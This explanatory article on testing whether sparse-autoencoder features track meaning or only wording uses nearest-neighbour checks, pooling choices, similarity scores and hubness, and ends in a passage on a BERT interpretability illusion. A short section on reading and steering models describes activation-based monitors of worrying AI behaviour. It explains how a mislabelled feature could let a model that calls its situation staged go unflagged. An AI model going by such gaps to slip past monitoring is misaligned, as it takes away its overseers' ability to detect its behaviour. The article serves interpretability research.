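# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features are conceptual with nearest neighbours

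## What a sparse autoencoder encodes and what makes a feature conceptual

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites that activity as a short list of active units called features, and its users commonly attach a concept to each, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic text or the symptoms of meningitis. One way to test whether a feature represents the concept attached to it is to take a text, find the texts with the most similar lists of features, and check whether these nearest neighbours share the text's meaning or only its words. Interpreting the result requires knowing what the lists contain and having a definition of "conceptual" that a feature could fail to meet.

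### From activations to a code

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Each layer updates this list using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last layer's list to predict the next token.

A single entry in the list, called a neuron, often has no one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. Any one neuron then takes part in many combinations. These combinations seldom interfere with each other because few features are present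 in any one piece of text.

That explanation is now in dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the mixed neurons of early models had more ordinary causes. He estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work solid but in some ways overstated. If Cammarata is right, SAEs are less necessary, but researchers can still test whether a neuron tracks meaning or wording, as they can with an SAE feature.

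An SAE looks for the combinations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code z:

z = f(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

Here x is a list of d numbers and z a longer list of m numbers, one per feature. The encoder first subtracts a learned offset b. Each row of the matrix W_enc holds one direction in the space of activations, and multiplying by it measures how far x points that way. The term b_enc shifts each score and so acts as a threshold, and f turns negative scores into zeros. In the TopK variant, f also discards all but the k largest scores. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

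x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is b plus the sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's strength in z.

Training sets two pressures against each other. A common form of the loss, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give in their introduction to the method, is

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the strengths in z, so it penalises codes that spread over many features. Neither term depends on what the features mean. λ sets the weight of the sparsity term relative to the squared error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE with no sparsity pressure could reproduce its input without separating anything, while too much pressure makes it lose information.

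SAEs vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues focused on one that expanded 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and allowed an average of 128 features to be active at a time.

Take the sentence "The doctor was late." An SAE normally encodes each token separately, so a code for the whole sentence requires some way of pooling. Wang and colleagues average the codes of the tokens; other researchers keep each feature's maximum. With the maximum, an invented SAE of 16,384 features might produce this:

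| Feature | Token where it peaks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The token "doctor" | doctor | 6.2 |
| "The" at the start of a sentence | The | 5.1 |
| Sentence ending in a full stop | . | 4.4 |
| Medical people | doctor | 3.9 |
| Delay or missed appointments | late | 2.7 |

The other 16,379 entries are zero. The five features in the table form the sentence's active set, and the full list of strengths, including the zeros, is the sentence's code.

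Real codes are less tidy. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) used Bricken and colleagues' SAE to look up the word "growing" in "Whenever I find myself growing grim", from *Moby Dick*. Four features were noticeably active. One, at 45% of its maximum strength, responds to "grow" and its inflections. The other three, at 8% to 15%, respond to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. Most tokens activate more features, some of which are hard to interpret.

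### Two conditions for a conceptual feature

To give a feature a label such as "medical people", a person or, more often, a language model usually compares texts on which the feature is strong with texts on which it is weak, and names what the strong ones have in common. If the strong texts all contain the word "doctor", they share both a word and a subject, and a label for either would fit the examples equally well.

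A concept here is a category of meaning that people can state and apply to new items in different wordings. Surface form is everything else about a text: its words, spelling, script and formatting. A feature is conceptual if it is active on the same meaning in different wordings and inactive when a text keeps the wording but changes the meaning. Neither condition is enough alone. A feature that was active on every text would meet the first condition, since it would be active on medical people under any description, but it would fail the second. A feature that was active only on the exact sentence "The doctor was late." would fail the first, even though it would almost never be active on a text with a different meaning.

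Three of the invented features show the difference when the sentence changes.

| Sentence | Token "doctor" | Medical people | Ends in a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was late. | active | active | active |
| Was the surgeon late? | silent | active | silent |
| They tried to doctor the accounts. | active | silent | active |
| The train was late. | silent | silent | active |

All three features look alike on the original sentence. The token feature fails to activate on the sentence about the surgeon but activates on the one about fraud, and the full-stop feature activates wherever there is a full stop. Only the "medical people" feature activates for the surgeon and not for the fraud.

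The full-stop feature has a clear description that anyone could apply. Peng and colleagues would call it interpretable, because they define a concept as any qualitative characteristic an input may have, and their examples include "something that ends in 'it'". A feature can therefore score high on interpretability without being conceptual.

Researchers who study reasoning have arrived at much the same two conditions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, require that a reasoning feature stay active when the text is paraphrased and stay inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases like "therefore". Wang and colleagues give two examples for backtracking, where a reasoner abandons one plan for another. A speaker who finds a route blocked and proposes going back to try another is backtracking without using the word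 "wait", while a request to wait by the entrance uses the word but involves no backtracking.

A test of whether a feature is conceptual has to account for the order in which a language model reads. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out that in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", the model cannot distinguish the two meanings at the word "bar", because the words that would help come later. No feature computed from the activation at "bar" could distinguish them either. A fair example puts the helpful words first, such as "tried to" before "doctor".

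The two conditions are also matters of degree. The "grow" feature in Grindrod's example responds mainly to forms of that verb, but it also responds more weakly to "rise" and "expand". Whether it counts as a feature for the concept of growth or for the word "grow" depends on how strong a response is required.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not guarantee concepts

Grindrod argues by analogy that a set of features can rebuild an activation without being the parts of its meaning. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would recur. You could recombine them to rebuild many different words, but no column would hold a piece of any word's meaning.

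The problem is worse in language models, because the activation at a token depends heavily on which token it is. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the activation just by recording the token. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Of the first 21 features in the layer 8 SAE, they attributed nine to single tokens, such as "told", "With" and "example". Only a few looked more complex, such as one for adjectives related to fame.

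They offer two reasons. First, an activation depends mostly on the last few tokens, even deep in the model. Cutting the context to the last three tokens left GPT-2 small's activations close to those from the full text. Second, in the corpus they examined, many short token sequences appear over a million times more often than an arbitrary sequence. The squared error counts every occurrence, so a feature that helps reconstruct a frequent token lowers the loss far more often than a feature for an uncommon idea. Consistent with this, the SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features.

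Dooms and Wilhelm then changed the incentive. They gave the decoder a lookup table with one learned vector per token, so that the reconstruction became

x̂ = W_dec z + b + W_lookup(t)

where t is the current token. The encoder stayed as it was, but the features no longer had to supply the token's identity. In the resulting SAEs fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token. In a blind rating, the average complexity of features from a TopK SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, though with 20 features per SAE the two researchers themselves treat that as preliminary. The lookup table is better evidence than the headcount of token features, since it shows that many of those features existed because the loss paid for them.

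The number of features counted as single-token depends heavily on the rule. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature only if one whole word and its variants dominated the 20 tokens that activate it most. They found 364 such features across all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first. The total equals 1.48% of the width of a single layer; the corresponding figures for the larger models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B are 0.47% and 0.14%. Dropping the whole-word requirement raised the count from 364 to 4,227. Dooms and Wilhelm also count fragments of words, and features that several tokens share, such as one for "weeks", "months" and "years". Both results can therefore be right, and a feature that fails the strict rule is not necessarily conceptual. Wang and colleagues tested for meaning more directly. They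 drew 1,000 features at random from a standard SAE and passed a feature if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, each from a different document, shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule could explain. In a blinded assessment, 17.2% passed. Some of the rest may have had no coherent pattern.

Sparsity also favours signals concentrated in one direction over signals spread across many, as Ma and colleagues show in a simplified model. Suppose a verbal cue such as "wait" has strength 1 along a single direction, while the reasoning around it, which people can phrase in countless ways, has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, roughly 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.6, the best sparse code subtracts 0.3 from every coordinate and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but by their bound at most about 0.3% of the reasoning's energy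 (the sum of squares) remains. The argument assumes that the reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a language model did represent backtracking along one direction, sparsity would preserve it as readily as the cue. The theorem therefore shows that this bias is possible, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

Their experiments suggest that it is large, at least for reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary text, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text with no reasoning in it. This alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. They then used a language model to write counterexamples for 248 of the features whose activation had not risen, and none passed as a reasoning feature. The test was strict, because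 the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few failures in each direction, and the procedure did not estimate how often a feature would fail on ordinary text.

Sparsity can also leave gaps in a feature that is otherwise conceptual. *SAEBench* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a "starts with S" feature activates on 95% of the tokens that start with S but not on an arbitrary 5%, because other features activate on those instead. A "medical people" feature could similarly fail to activate on "surgeon" if the SAE has a separate feature for surgeons, since leaving the general feature off reduces the number of active features.

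The language model may still represent concepts that the SAE's features miss. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to the SAE method, particularly its treatment of each token as unrelated to its neighbours. A sentence about photosynthesis is about plant biology throughout, whereas "plural noun" applies only to certain words, and the standard loss doesn't favour the steadier property. When they added a training term that rewards some features for staying steady across adjacent tokens, simple classifiers recovered a text's subject from the codes more accurately, even though the language model was the same. A poor result on a test of meaning is therefore primarily evidence about the SAE, and other SAEs, including some that encode longer passages, may do better on the same activations.

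### Reading and steering a model

People who use SAEs to read a model need the feature labels to be right. Researchers at Anthropic look for features that are active in transcripts of worrying behaviour, then use them to monitor other transcripts (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). The same note describes many features as "boring" because they track syntax or the specific tokens a model uses to word a decision. If a feature labelled "the model suspects a test" in fact tracks the token "test", a monitor built on it would flag a transcript about a blood test and miss one in which the model called the situation staged. Such mistakes are becoming more serious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that a model's outputs and written reasoning reveal less of its thinking than they used to, which makes methods that inspect activations more urgent.

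The same difficulty arises in steering, where a researcher adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations and watches how the output changes. If the feature tracks the token "wait", the model may just write "wait" more often, and Ma and colleagues warn against mistaking such a change of style for a change in reasoning. Good labels seem to help. *Steering LLMs?* used feature labels from labelled datasets instead of a language model's guesses, and found that SAEs steer substantially better than an earlier evaluation had reported.

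Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to discover concepts nobody had thought to name, such as what makes a news headline attract readers. In the large evaluations they review, SAEs did not beat simpler methods at detecting or steering towards a concept that the researcher had named in advance. When SAEs are used for discovery, the researcher reports the feature's label as the finding. If a feature labelled "protest" predicts clicks but responds only to the word, the researcher will wrongly report that protest as a subject predicts clicks.

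## How a top-k nearest-neighbour check works

A top-k nearest-neighbour check starts with a query item and a pool of candidates. The researcher encodes them all with the SAE, ranks the candidates by how similar their codes are to the query's, and examines the top k. If these share the query's meaning more often than the top results of a word-matching search do, the codes carry information about meaning as well as wording. Several choices in this procedure can change the result. Even a perfect result does not establish that any single feature is conceptual, because the check compares whole codes.

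### Choosing items and pooling their codes

To separate meaning from wording, the pool needs some texts that express the query's meaning in other words and some that use its words with another meaning. The texts should also be similar in length and context, since the SAE encodes those too. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) drew 30,000 snippets from The Pile, a large public collection of text, cut each to 100 characters and added the prefix "Fact: ". When they compared single words, they placed each one in the frame "This is a …", so that every word had the same context, and encoded only the word's own tokens.

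The researcher then pools the token codes into one code per item. Write z_t for the code of token t in a text of T tokens, and z_t,j for the strength of feature j there. Three common choices are

mean: z_j = (1/T) Σ_t z_t,j

maximum: z_j = max_t z_t,j

union: S = {j : z_t,j > 0 for at least one t}

The mean gives more weight to features that stay active throughout a text. A feature that is active on one token in twenty keeps only a twentieth of its strength. The maximum keeps a feature's peak activation, however brief, and the union discards strength.

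Some researchers sum the token codes instead, which gives the same cosine similarities as the mean because cosine ignores vector length. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used sums in a system that searches documents by SAE features instead of words. Retrieval was slightly but consistently worse when they used the maximum. They suspect that repeated weak activations carry useful evidence that the maximum discards.

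### Ranking the candidates and scoring the list

Two measures of similarity are common. Cosine similarity compares strengths:

cos(z, z′) = z·z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

Jaccard overlap compares active sets:

J(S, S′) = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

Both similarity measures range from 0 to 1 here because the codes have no negative entries. The researcher computes one of them between the query and every other candidate, then keeps the k candidates with the highest scores.

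The relevance rule determines which candidates count as sharing the query's meaning, and the researcher has to fix it before looking at the neighbours because the result can depend on it. For example, Bolik and colleagues display a group of neighbours that are all openings of disambiguation pages with the phrase "may refer to", for terms as different as a frog, an airport code and a film. These neighbours are all relevant to one another if relevance means the same kind of page, but none are if it means the same subject.

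Write R(q) for the relevant candidates of query q and T_k(q) for its top k. Then

Precision@k = |T_k(q) ∩ R(q)| / k

Recall@k = |T_k(q) ∩ R(q)| / |R(q)|

and the researcher averages each over many queries. When every query has a single correct partner, such as its own paraphrase, Precision@5 cannot exceed 0.2 even if the search is perfect. Recall@5 is easier to read in that case, because it is simply the share of queries whose partner made the top five.

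These scores mean little unless they are compared with chance. A random ordering of N candidates puts any given one in the top k with probability k/N. With one correct partner, chance Recall@5 is therefore 5/N, or 5% in a pool of 100 and 0.05% in a pool of 10,000. Chance Precision@k is |R(q)|/N for any k, so if a fifth of the pool shares the query's category, a random list has a precision of 20% on average.

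A search can easily beat chance because related texts tend to share words. A lexical baseline runs the same search on words alone, often with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for document length. On some collections, word matching is nearly enough. Clavié and colleagues report that BM25 reaches a Recall@20 above 95% on the LIMIT benchmark, where the strongest models that compress each text into a single vector score under 10%. A high score on LIMIT would therefore not be evidence that a code captures meaning.

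A dense baseline runs the search on the activations from which the SAE computed its codes, pooled in the same way. If the codes do as well as the activations, the SAE has kept the information the language model already had, and if they do worse, it has lost some. The codes can also do better, because they weight the same information differently. The scoring formula has to stay the same too. If a search applies BM25 to codes and cosine similarity to activations, a difference in the results could come from either the representation or the formula.

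### A worked example

Suppose the query is "The doctor was late", its paraphrase is "A surgeon arrived behind schedule", and the pool also contains "The doctor was paid". An invented SAE with very few features encodes them as follows.

| Feature | The doctor was late | A surgeon arrived behind schedule | The doctor was paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medical people | active | active | active |
| 2. Delay | active | active | – |
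| 3. The word "doctor" | active | – | active |
| 4. The word "was" | active | – | active |
| 5. The word "surgeon" | – | active | – |
| 6. The word "schedule" | – | active | – |
| 7. Payment | – | – | active |

The query has the active set {1, 2, 3, 4} and the paraphrase has {1, 2, 5, 6}. They share two of the six features active in either, an overlap of 0.33. "The doctor was paid", which uses the same words as the query, has {1, 3, 4, 7}. It shares three of five features with the query, an overlap of 0.6, so it ranks above the paraphrase.

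Features 1 and 2 behaved as conceptual features should. They were active on the paraphrase despite the new wording, and the delay feature was inactive on the sentence about pay. The paraphrase ranked lower because the features for "doctor" and "was" count as much as the conceptual ones. A code can therefore contain good conceptual features and still produce a poor neighbour list.

Cosine similarity can reverse the order of the neighbours. If features 1, 2 and 7 have strength 3 and the word features have strength 1, the query's cosine similarity is 18/20, or 0.9, with the paraphrase and 11/20, or 0.55, with "The doctor was paid". If the strengths are swapped, the cosine similarities are 0.1 and 0.95. Swapping the strengths doesn't change the Jaccard overlaps.

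The score also depends on the rest of the pool. If we add 998 unrelated sentences, each with four active features and at most one in common with the query, the paraphrase ranks second out of 1,000. Recall@1 is then 0 and Recall@5 is 1, where chance would give 0.5%. Ranking by word overlap would not have found the paraphrase, which shares no word with the query and so ties with every other sentence that shares none. If we then add four more sentences such as "The doctor was tall", each with a feature overlap of 0.6 with the query, the paraphrase drops to sixth and Recall@5 falls to 0, although neither its code nor the query's has changed.

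### Items near items, and features near features

Researchers use nearest neighbours and ranked examples for different purposes, but it is easy to treat a result from one check as evidence about what the other tests.

| Check | What the researcher ranks | What the ranking uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of an item | other items | similarity of whole codes |
| Top-activating examples | items | strength of one feature |
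| Neighbours of a feature | other features | cosine between decoder directions |

Top-activating examples are direct evidence about a single feature, but they show only the inputs that activate it most strongly. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. They print the eight captions that most strongly activate a feature they named "smile", and each contains "smile", "smiles" or "smiling". The captions alone fit a feature for the word as well as one for the concept. The feature's strongest images also show smiles, which is much better evidence for the concept.

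Two features with similar decoder directions push the reconstruction in similar ways, but they need not be active on similar texts. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped 2,048 features of a GPT-2 small SAE into ten clusters by decoder cosine and labelled each feature by whether the tokens near its strong activations were mostly letters, digits or symbols. None of the clusters had letters as its most common label. Grouping the features by counts of those tokens matched the labels better, with an average purity of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for decoder cosine. The labels are crude and the texts were synthetic, but the result suggests caution in inferring shared content from decoder geometry.

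Some maps group features by their written descriptions rather than by their codes or decoder directions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model describe each of 36,864 features and placed features with similar descriptions together. Such a map is useful for browsing, but a feature with a wrong description is placed among the wrong neighbours, and readers can't tell this from the map.

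### Why good neighbours do not establish conceptual features

An SAE can get its good neighbours from the language model. Take two reconstructions, x̂ = W_dec z + b and x̂′ = W_dec z′ + b, subtract b from each, and form their inner product:

(x̂ − b)·(x̂′ − b) = (W_dec z)·(W_dec z′) = zᵀ G z′, where G = W_decᵀ W_dec

The entry G_ij is the inner product of the decoder directions of features i and j. If every direction has length 1, as is conventional, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are cosines. Separating the two kinds of entry gives

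zᵀ G z′ = Σ_i z_i z′_i + Σ_i≠j G_ij z_i z′_j

The sum over i is the inner product of the codes. If the directions of the active features are nearly orthogonal, the sum over pairs is close to zero, so the codes have almost the same inner products as the centred reconstructions. Their lengths, and therefore their cosine similarities, are also almost the same. If reconstruction is also accurate, an item's neighbours by code are roughly its neighbours by activation, whatever the individual features mean. The argument also applies to mean pooling, because the decoder is linear apart from b, but it does not apply to pooling by maximum or union.

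G cannot equal the identity for the whole dictionary, because there are more features than dimensions. Its effect on a comparison depends on how far it departs from the identity on the features active in the items compared. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a mean cosine of only 0.002 to 0.003 between the decoder directions of their SAEs, but even cosines this small can add up. If two codes each have 100 active features of strength 1, and 20 of those features are in common, their inner product is 20. If the remaining 9,980 pairs of features have an average cosine of 0.0025, they add about another 25. The ranking may change unless this addition is about the same for every candidate.

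Some feature directions are much further from perpendicular. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It found that the cosine between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's was substantially higher than for random directions, although near-duplicates were rare. If one text activates a "surgeon" feature, another activates a "physician" feature, and the two directions are similar, the texts' activations will be closer than their codes, because comparing the codes treats the two features as unrelated.

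In practice, much of the neighbour structure in SAE codes seems to come from the dense activations. Bolik and colleagues ranked words by the Jaccard overlap of their codes and by the cosine similarity of their activations at the same layer, and the two rankings were strongly but imperfectly correlated. A dense baseline is therefore needed to tell how much of a good result comes from the SAE.

A separate argument applies even when the codes do better than the activations. Take any rotation matrix Q and replace every code z by Qz. Since

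(Qz)·(Qz′) = zᵀ Qᵀ Q z′ = z·z′

all lengths and cosines stay the same, and so does every neighbour list. The coordinates do not. Suppose "medical people" and "delay" are the only two features, and rotate them by 45 degrees. One new coordinate is the sum of the two divided by √2 and the other is their difference divided by √2. A text about a doctor and a text about a late train now have equal values on the sum, and neither coordinate corresponds to a concept. With thousands of features, a typical rotation mixes all of them into every coordinate. The rotated codes are no longer sparse and contain negative numbers, so no SAE would produce them, but cosine neighbours cannot reveal the difference.

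Rotation changes active sets, so it does not preserve Jaccard overlap. Pairwise overlap also does not show whether any one feature is active on every paraphrase. Suppose three paraphrases have the active sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Each pair shares one feature out of three, and feature 1 is active on all three paraphrases. If the sets are instead {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, each pair has the same overlap, but no feature is active on all three. A researcher can tell these cases apart only by looking at which features the neighbours share.

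An SAE with random weights is a less artificial comparison than a rotation. Random projections into many dimensions roughly preserve which points are close together, so an untrained SAE's codes can have sensible neighbours even without training. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use untrained SAEs as a control for vision models. They match features to attributes that people have marked in images, then subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size to correct for the greater chance of lucky matches in larger dictionaries. The same control would suit a neighbour check.

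### Measuring how well an SAE preserves neighbourhoods

Since codes tend to inherit neighbours, several researchers measure the inheritance itself. The simplest measure compares two lists for each item. If A_i holds the k nearest neighbours of item i by activation and B_i its k nearest by code, the average overlap is

(1/N) Σ_i |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used this mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare different models. The score depends only on the order of distances, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, so any transformation that preserves the neighbour lists, such as a rotation of the codes, leaves it unchanged.

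CKNNA, short for centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, also takes account of how similar the neighbours are. Let K_ij be the similarity of items i and j by activation and L_ij their similarity by code, both after centring. Let M_ij be 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both spaces, and 0 otherwise. Then

A(K, L) = Σ_ij M_ij K_ij L_ij

CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) · A(L, L))

The score depends on which pairs the denominator includes. If A(K, K) covers all of the activations' own neighbour pairs, a pair lost in the codes lowers the score. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) instead uses the same mask of shared pairs in all three terms. This excludes lost pairs from the calculation, so two spaces with few neighbours in common can still score close to 1 if the similarities agree on those few. The researcher also has to choose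 a distance to select the neighbours and a kernel to measure their similarity.

The result also depends on k. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared scientific models and found that CKNNA rose steadily with k, while the models' ranking hardly changed. Scores computed with the same k can rank SAEs, but a score of 0.8 from one paper and 0.7 from another may differ only because the papers used different values of k.

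Zaigrajew and colleagues measured CKNNA between CLIP's representations of photographs and the codes of six SAEs, and got values from 0.76 to 0.87. Within each type of SAE, the version with more active features scored higher. For a TopK SAE, the score rose from 0.76 with 64 active features to 0.87 with 256. They describe this as a test of whether the codes preserve semantic structure. However, it compares the codes' neighbourhoods with CLIP's own, so a code that reproduced all of CLIP's confusions would get a perfect score. Klotz and colleagues class CKNNA among structural measures, which they consider useful for diagnosing training but not direct evidence that features correspond to concepts. That seems right, because rotating the codes would not change the score.

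### What distorts a neighbour list

Near-duplicates raise scores even when features don't capture meaning. If each news article appears four times in the pool, a program that matches only identical strings gets a Precision@3 of 1 under a same-subject rule. Removing exact copies does not solve the problem, because templates, quotations and light edits remain. Images have the same problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of a photograph of an Irish police vehicle. Searching by code and by CLIP's own representation gave the same nearest neighbour, another Irish police vehicle. The next neighbour by code showed the same type of vehicle from a different angle. Both are good matches, but a search by shape and colour might have found them too.

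Hubs are items that turn up among the neighbours of a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, define N_k(x) as the number of items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, since every item fills k places. The question is how unevenly the places fall, which they measure by the skewness

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. A value of 0 means a symmetric distribution, and a large positive value means that a few items appear on far more lists than the rest.

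In one simulation, researchers drew 10,000 random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and found each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They then counted how many neighbour lists each point appeared on. The skewness of these counts was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Points near the centre of the data are slightly closer to the other points, and in many dimensions all distances become similar, so this small difference is enough to put central points on many lists. Cosine distance avoided the problem for these points, but the researchers did not expect that to hold for most practical data. Across 50 real data sets, including texts represented by word counts, skewness generally rose with the number of dimensions, though less sharply than in the simulations.

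Modern text embeddings have hubs too. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested four pretrained models that turn texts into vectors. The skewness for ten neighbours ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, but was below 2 for every model on a collection of news items, so it depends on the texts as well as the method. In one of the models they trained themselves, some of the largest hubs were blank texts. The forum collection contained 268 texts that were empty or had only spaces, of which 252 appeared on no neighbour list and 10 appeared on more than 100 lists each.

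Hubs make the neighbour relation lopsided. If a text is among the ten nearest neighbours of a hundred others, at least ninety of those cannot be among its own ten. In a neighbour check, a hub appears on many lists and displaces better candidates. Nielsen and Hansen reduced the problem by giving each dimension the same bell-shaped distribution, scaling every vector to the same length, and replacing distances with an estimate of how likely two texts are to be each other's nearest neighbour. On the forum posts, this lowered the skewness to about 2 and cut the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7% to 9%. It made almost no difference where hubness was already low.

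*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven such corrections and observes that researchers have rarely considered whether hubs are always a nuisance. For example, a general introduction to medicine may be a hub because it is a reasonable neighbour for many medical texts. It therefore makes sense to compute N_k on the codes and read the items with the highest values before correcting anything.

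Features that are active on nearly everything also distort the check, because they make unrelated items look alike. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, others its part of speech, and others how uncertain the model is about the next token. When the researchers removed these features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no features this active appeared. This suggests that such features reflect something in the language model rather than an accident of SAE training.

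Pooling makes these features even more common. If a feature is active on each token independently with probability 10%, the probability that it is active somewhere in a 20-token text is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. For a 50-token text, it is 99.5%. Such features can also change the order of candidates. Suppose one candidate shares 2 out of 4 features with the query, an overlap of 0.5, and another shares 6 out of 10, an overlap of 0.6. Adding 20 features that are active on every item changes the overlaps to 22/24 (0.92) and 26/30 (0.87), which reverses the candidates' order.

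Some of these common features respond to different content in different texts. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of features whose directions are nearly opposite. In one passage, one feature was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Two texts can therefore share such a feature without sharing a subject. The inheritance argument also fails for opposite pairs, because G_ij is then close to −1. Two items that activate opposite members of a pair have opposite directions in activation space, while their codes only lack overlap on that pair.

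BM25 offers a remedy. It multiplies each feature's contribution by a weight that falls with the number of items n_j on which the feature is active:

weight_j = log((N − n_j + 0.5) / (n_j + 0.5))

In a pool of 10,000 items, a feature that is active on 100 of them gets a weight of 4.6, and one that is active on half gets 0. Features active on more than half get a negative weight, so the researcher has to decide whether to set it to zero. The weighting helps only with features that are common in the pool. In the worked example, removing the feature for "was" narrows the gap to 0.4 against 0.5, but "The doctor was paid" still ranks higher. The paraphrase ranks higher only if the feature for "doctor" is removed too, and that feature may be rare.

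Long texts activate more features than short ones, and this affects each measure differently. Jaccard overlap is at most the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger, so a text with 20 active features has an overlap of at most 0.1 with a text that has 200, even if all 20 are shared. Jaccard therefore favours candidates similar in length to the query, whatever their topic. A raw count of shared features favours long candidates instead.

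Bolik and colleagues avoided unions for their snippets because the sets could grow to cover much of the dictionary. For each token in one snippet, they found the token in the other with the most active features in common, and averaged these counts:

A(u, v) = (1/T) Σ_t max_l |S_u,t ∩ S_v,l|

Here S_u,t is the active set of token t in snippet u, which has T tokens, and l runs over the tokens of snippet v. The final measure is symmetric because it averages A(u, v) and A(v, u). Unlike a pooled code, it also shows which tokens account for a match. Snippet length still has some influence, since a longer snippet has more tokens to choose the best match from.

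The choice of k also affects the result. With k = 1, the result for each query depends on a single candidate, so one duplicate or hub can decide it. Recall@k never falls as k grows, and it reaches 1 when the list includes the whole pool. Precision@k cannot reach 1 once k exceeds the number of relevant items. With three relevant items, for example, Precision@10 is at most 0.3. In the worked example, the same codes gave a recall of 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 5, so a researcher who picked k after seeing the ranking could have reported either.

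## BERT neurons and untrained networks whose examples looked conceptual

Many checks of features end with someone reading a short list of texts and deciding what they have in common. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on such intuitions, which in some cases had already led to illusory progress. They recommended using intuition as a starting point for falsifiable hypotheses. Six months later, a group at Google published a case in which the examples formed clear patterns and pairs of readers usually agreed that a pattern was there, but the obvious conclusion was wrong.

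### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and listed the ones on which neuron 221 of the last layer was most active. The top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new football stadium or the ramming of a German bomber. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who looked at only one of these corpora would have found a plausible label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on which corpus they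 used.

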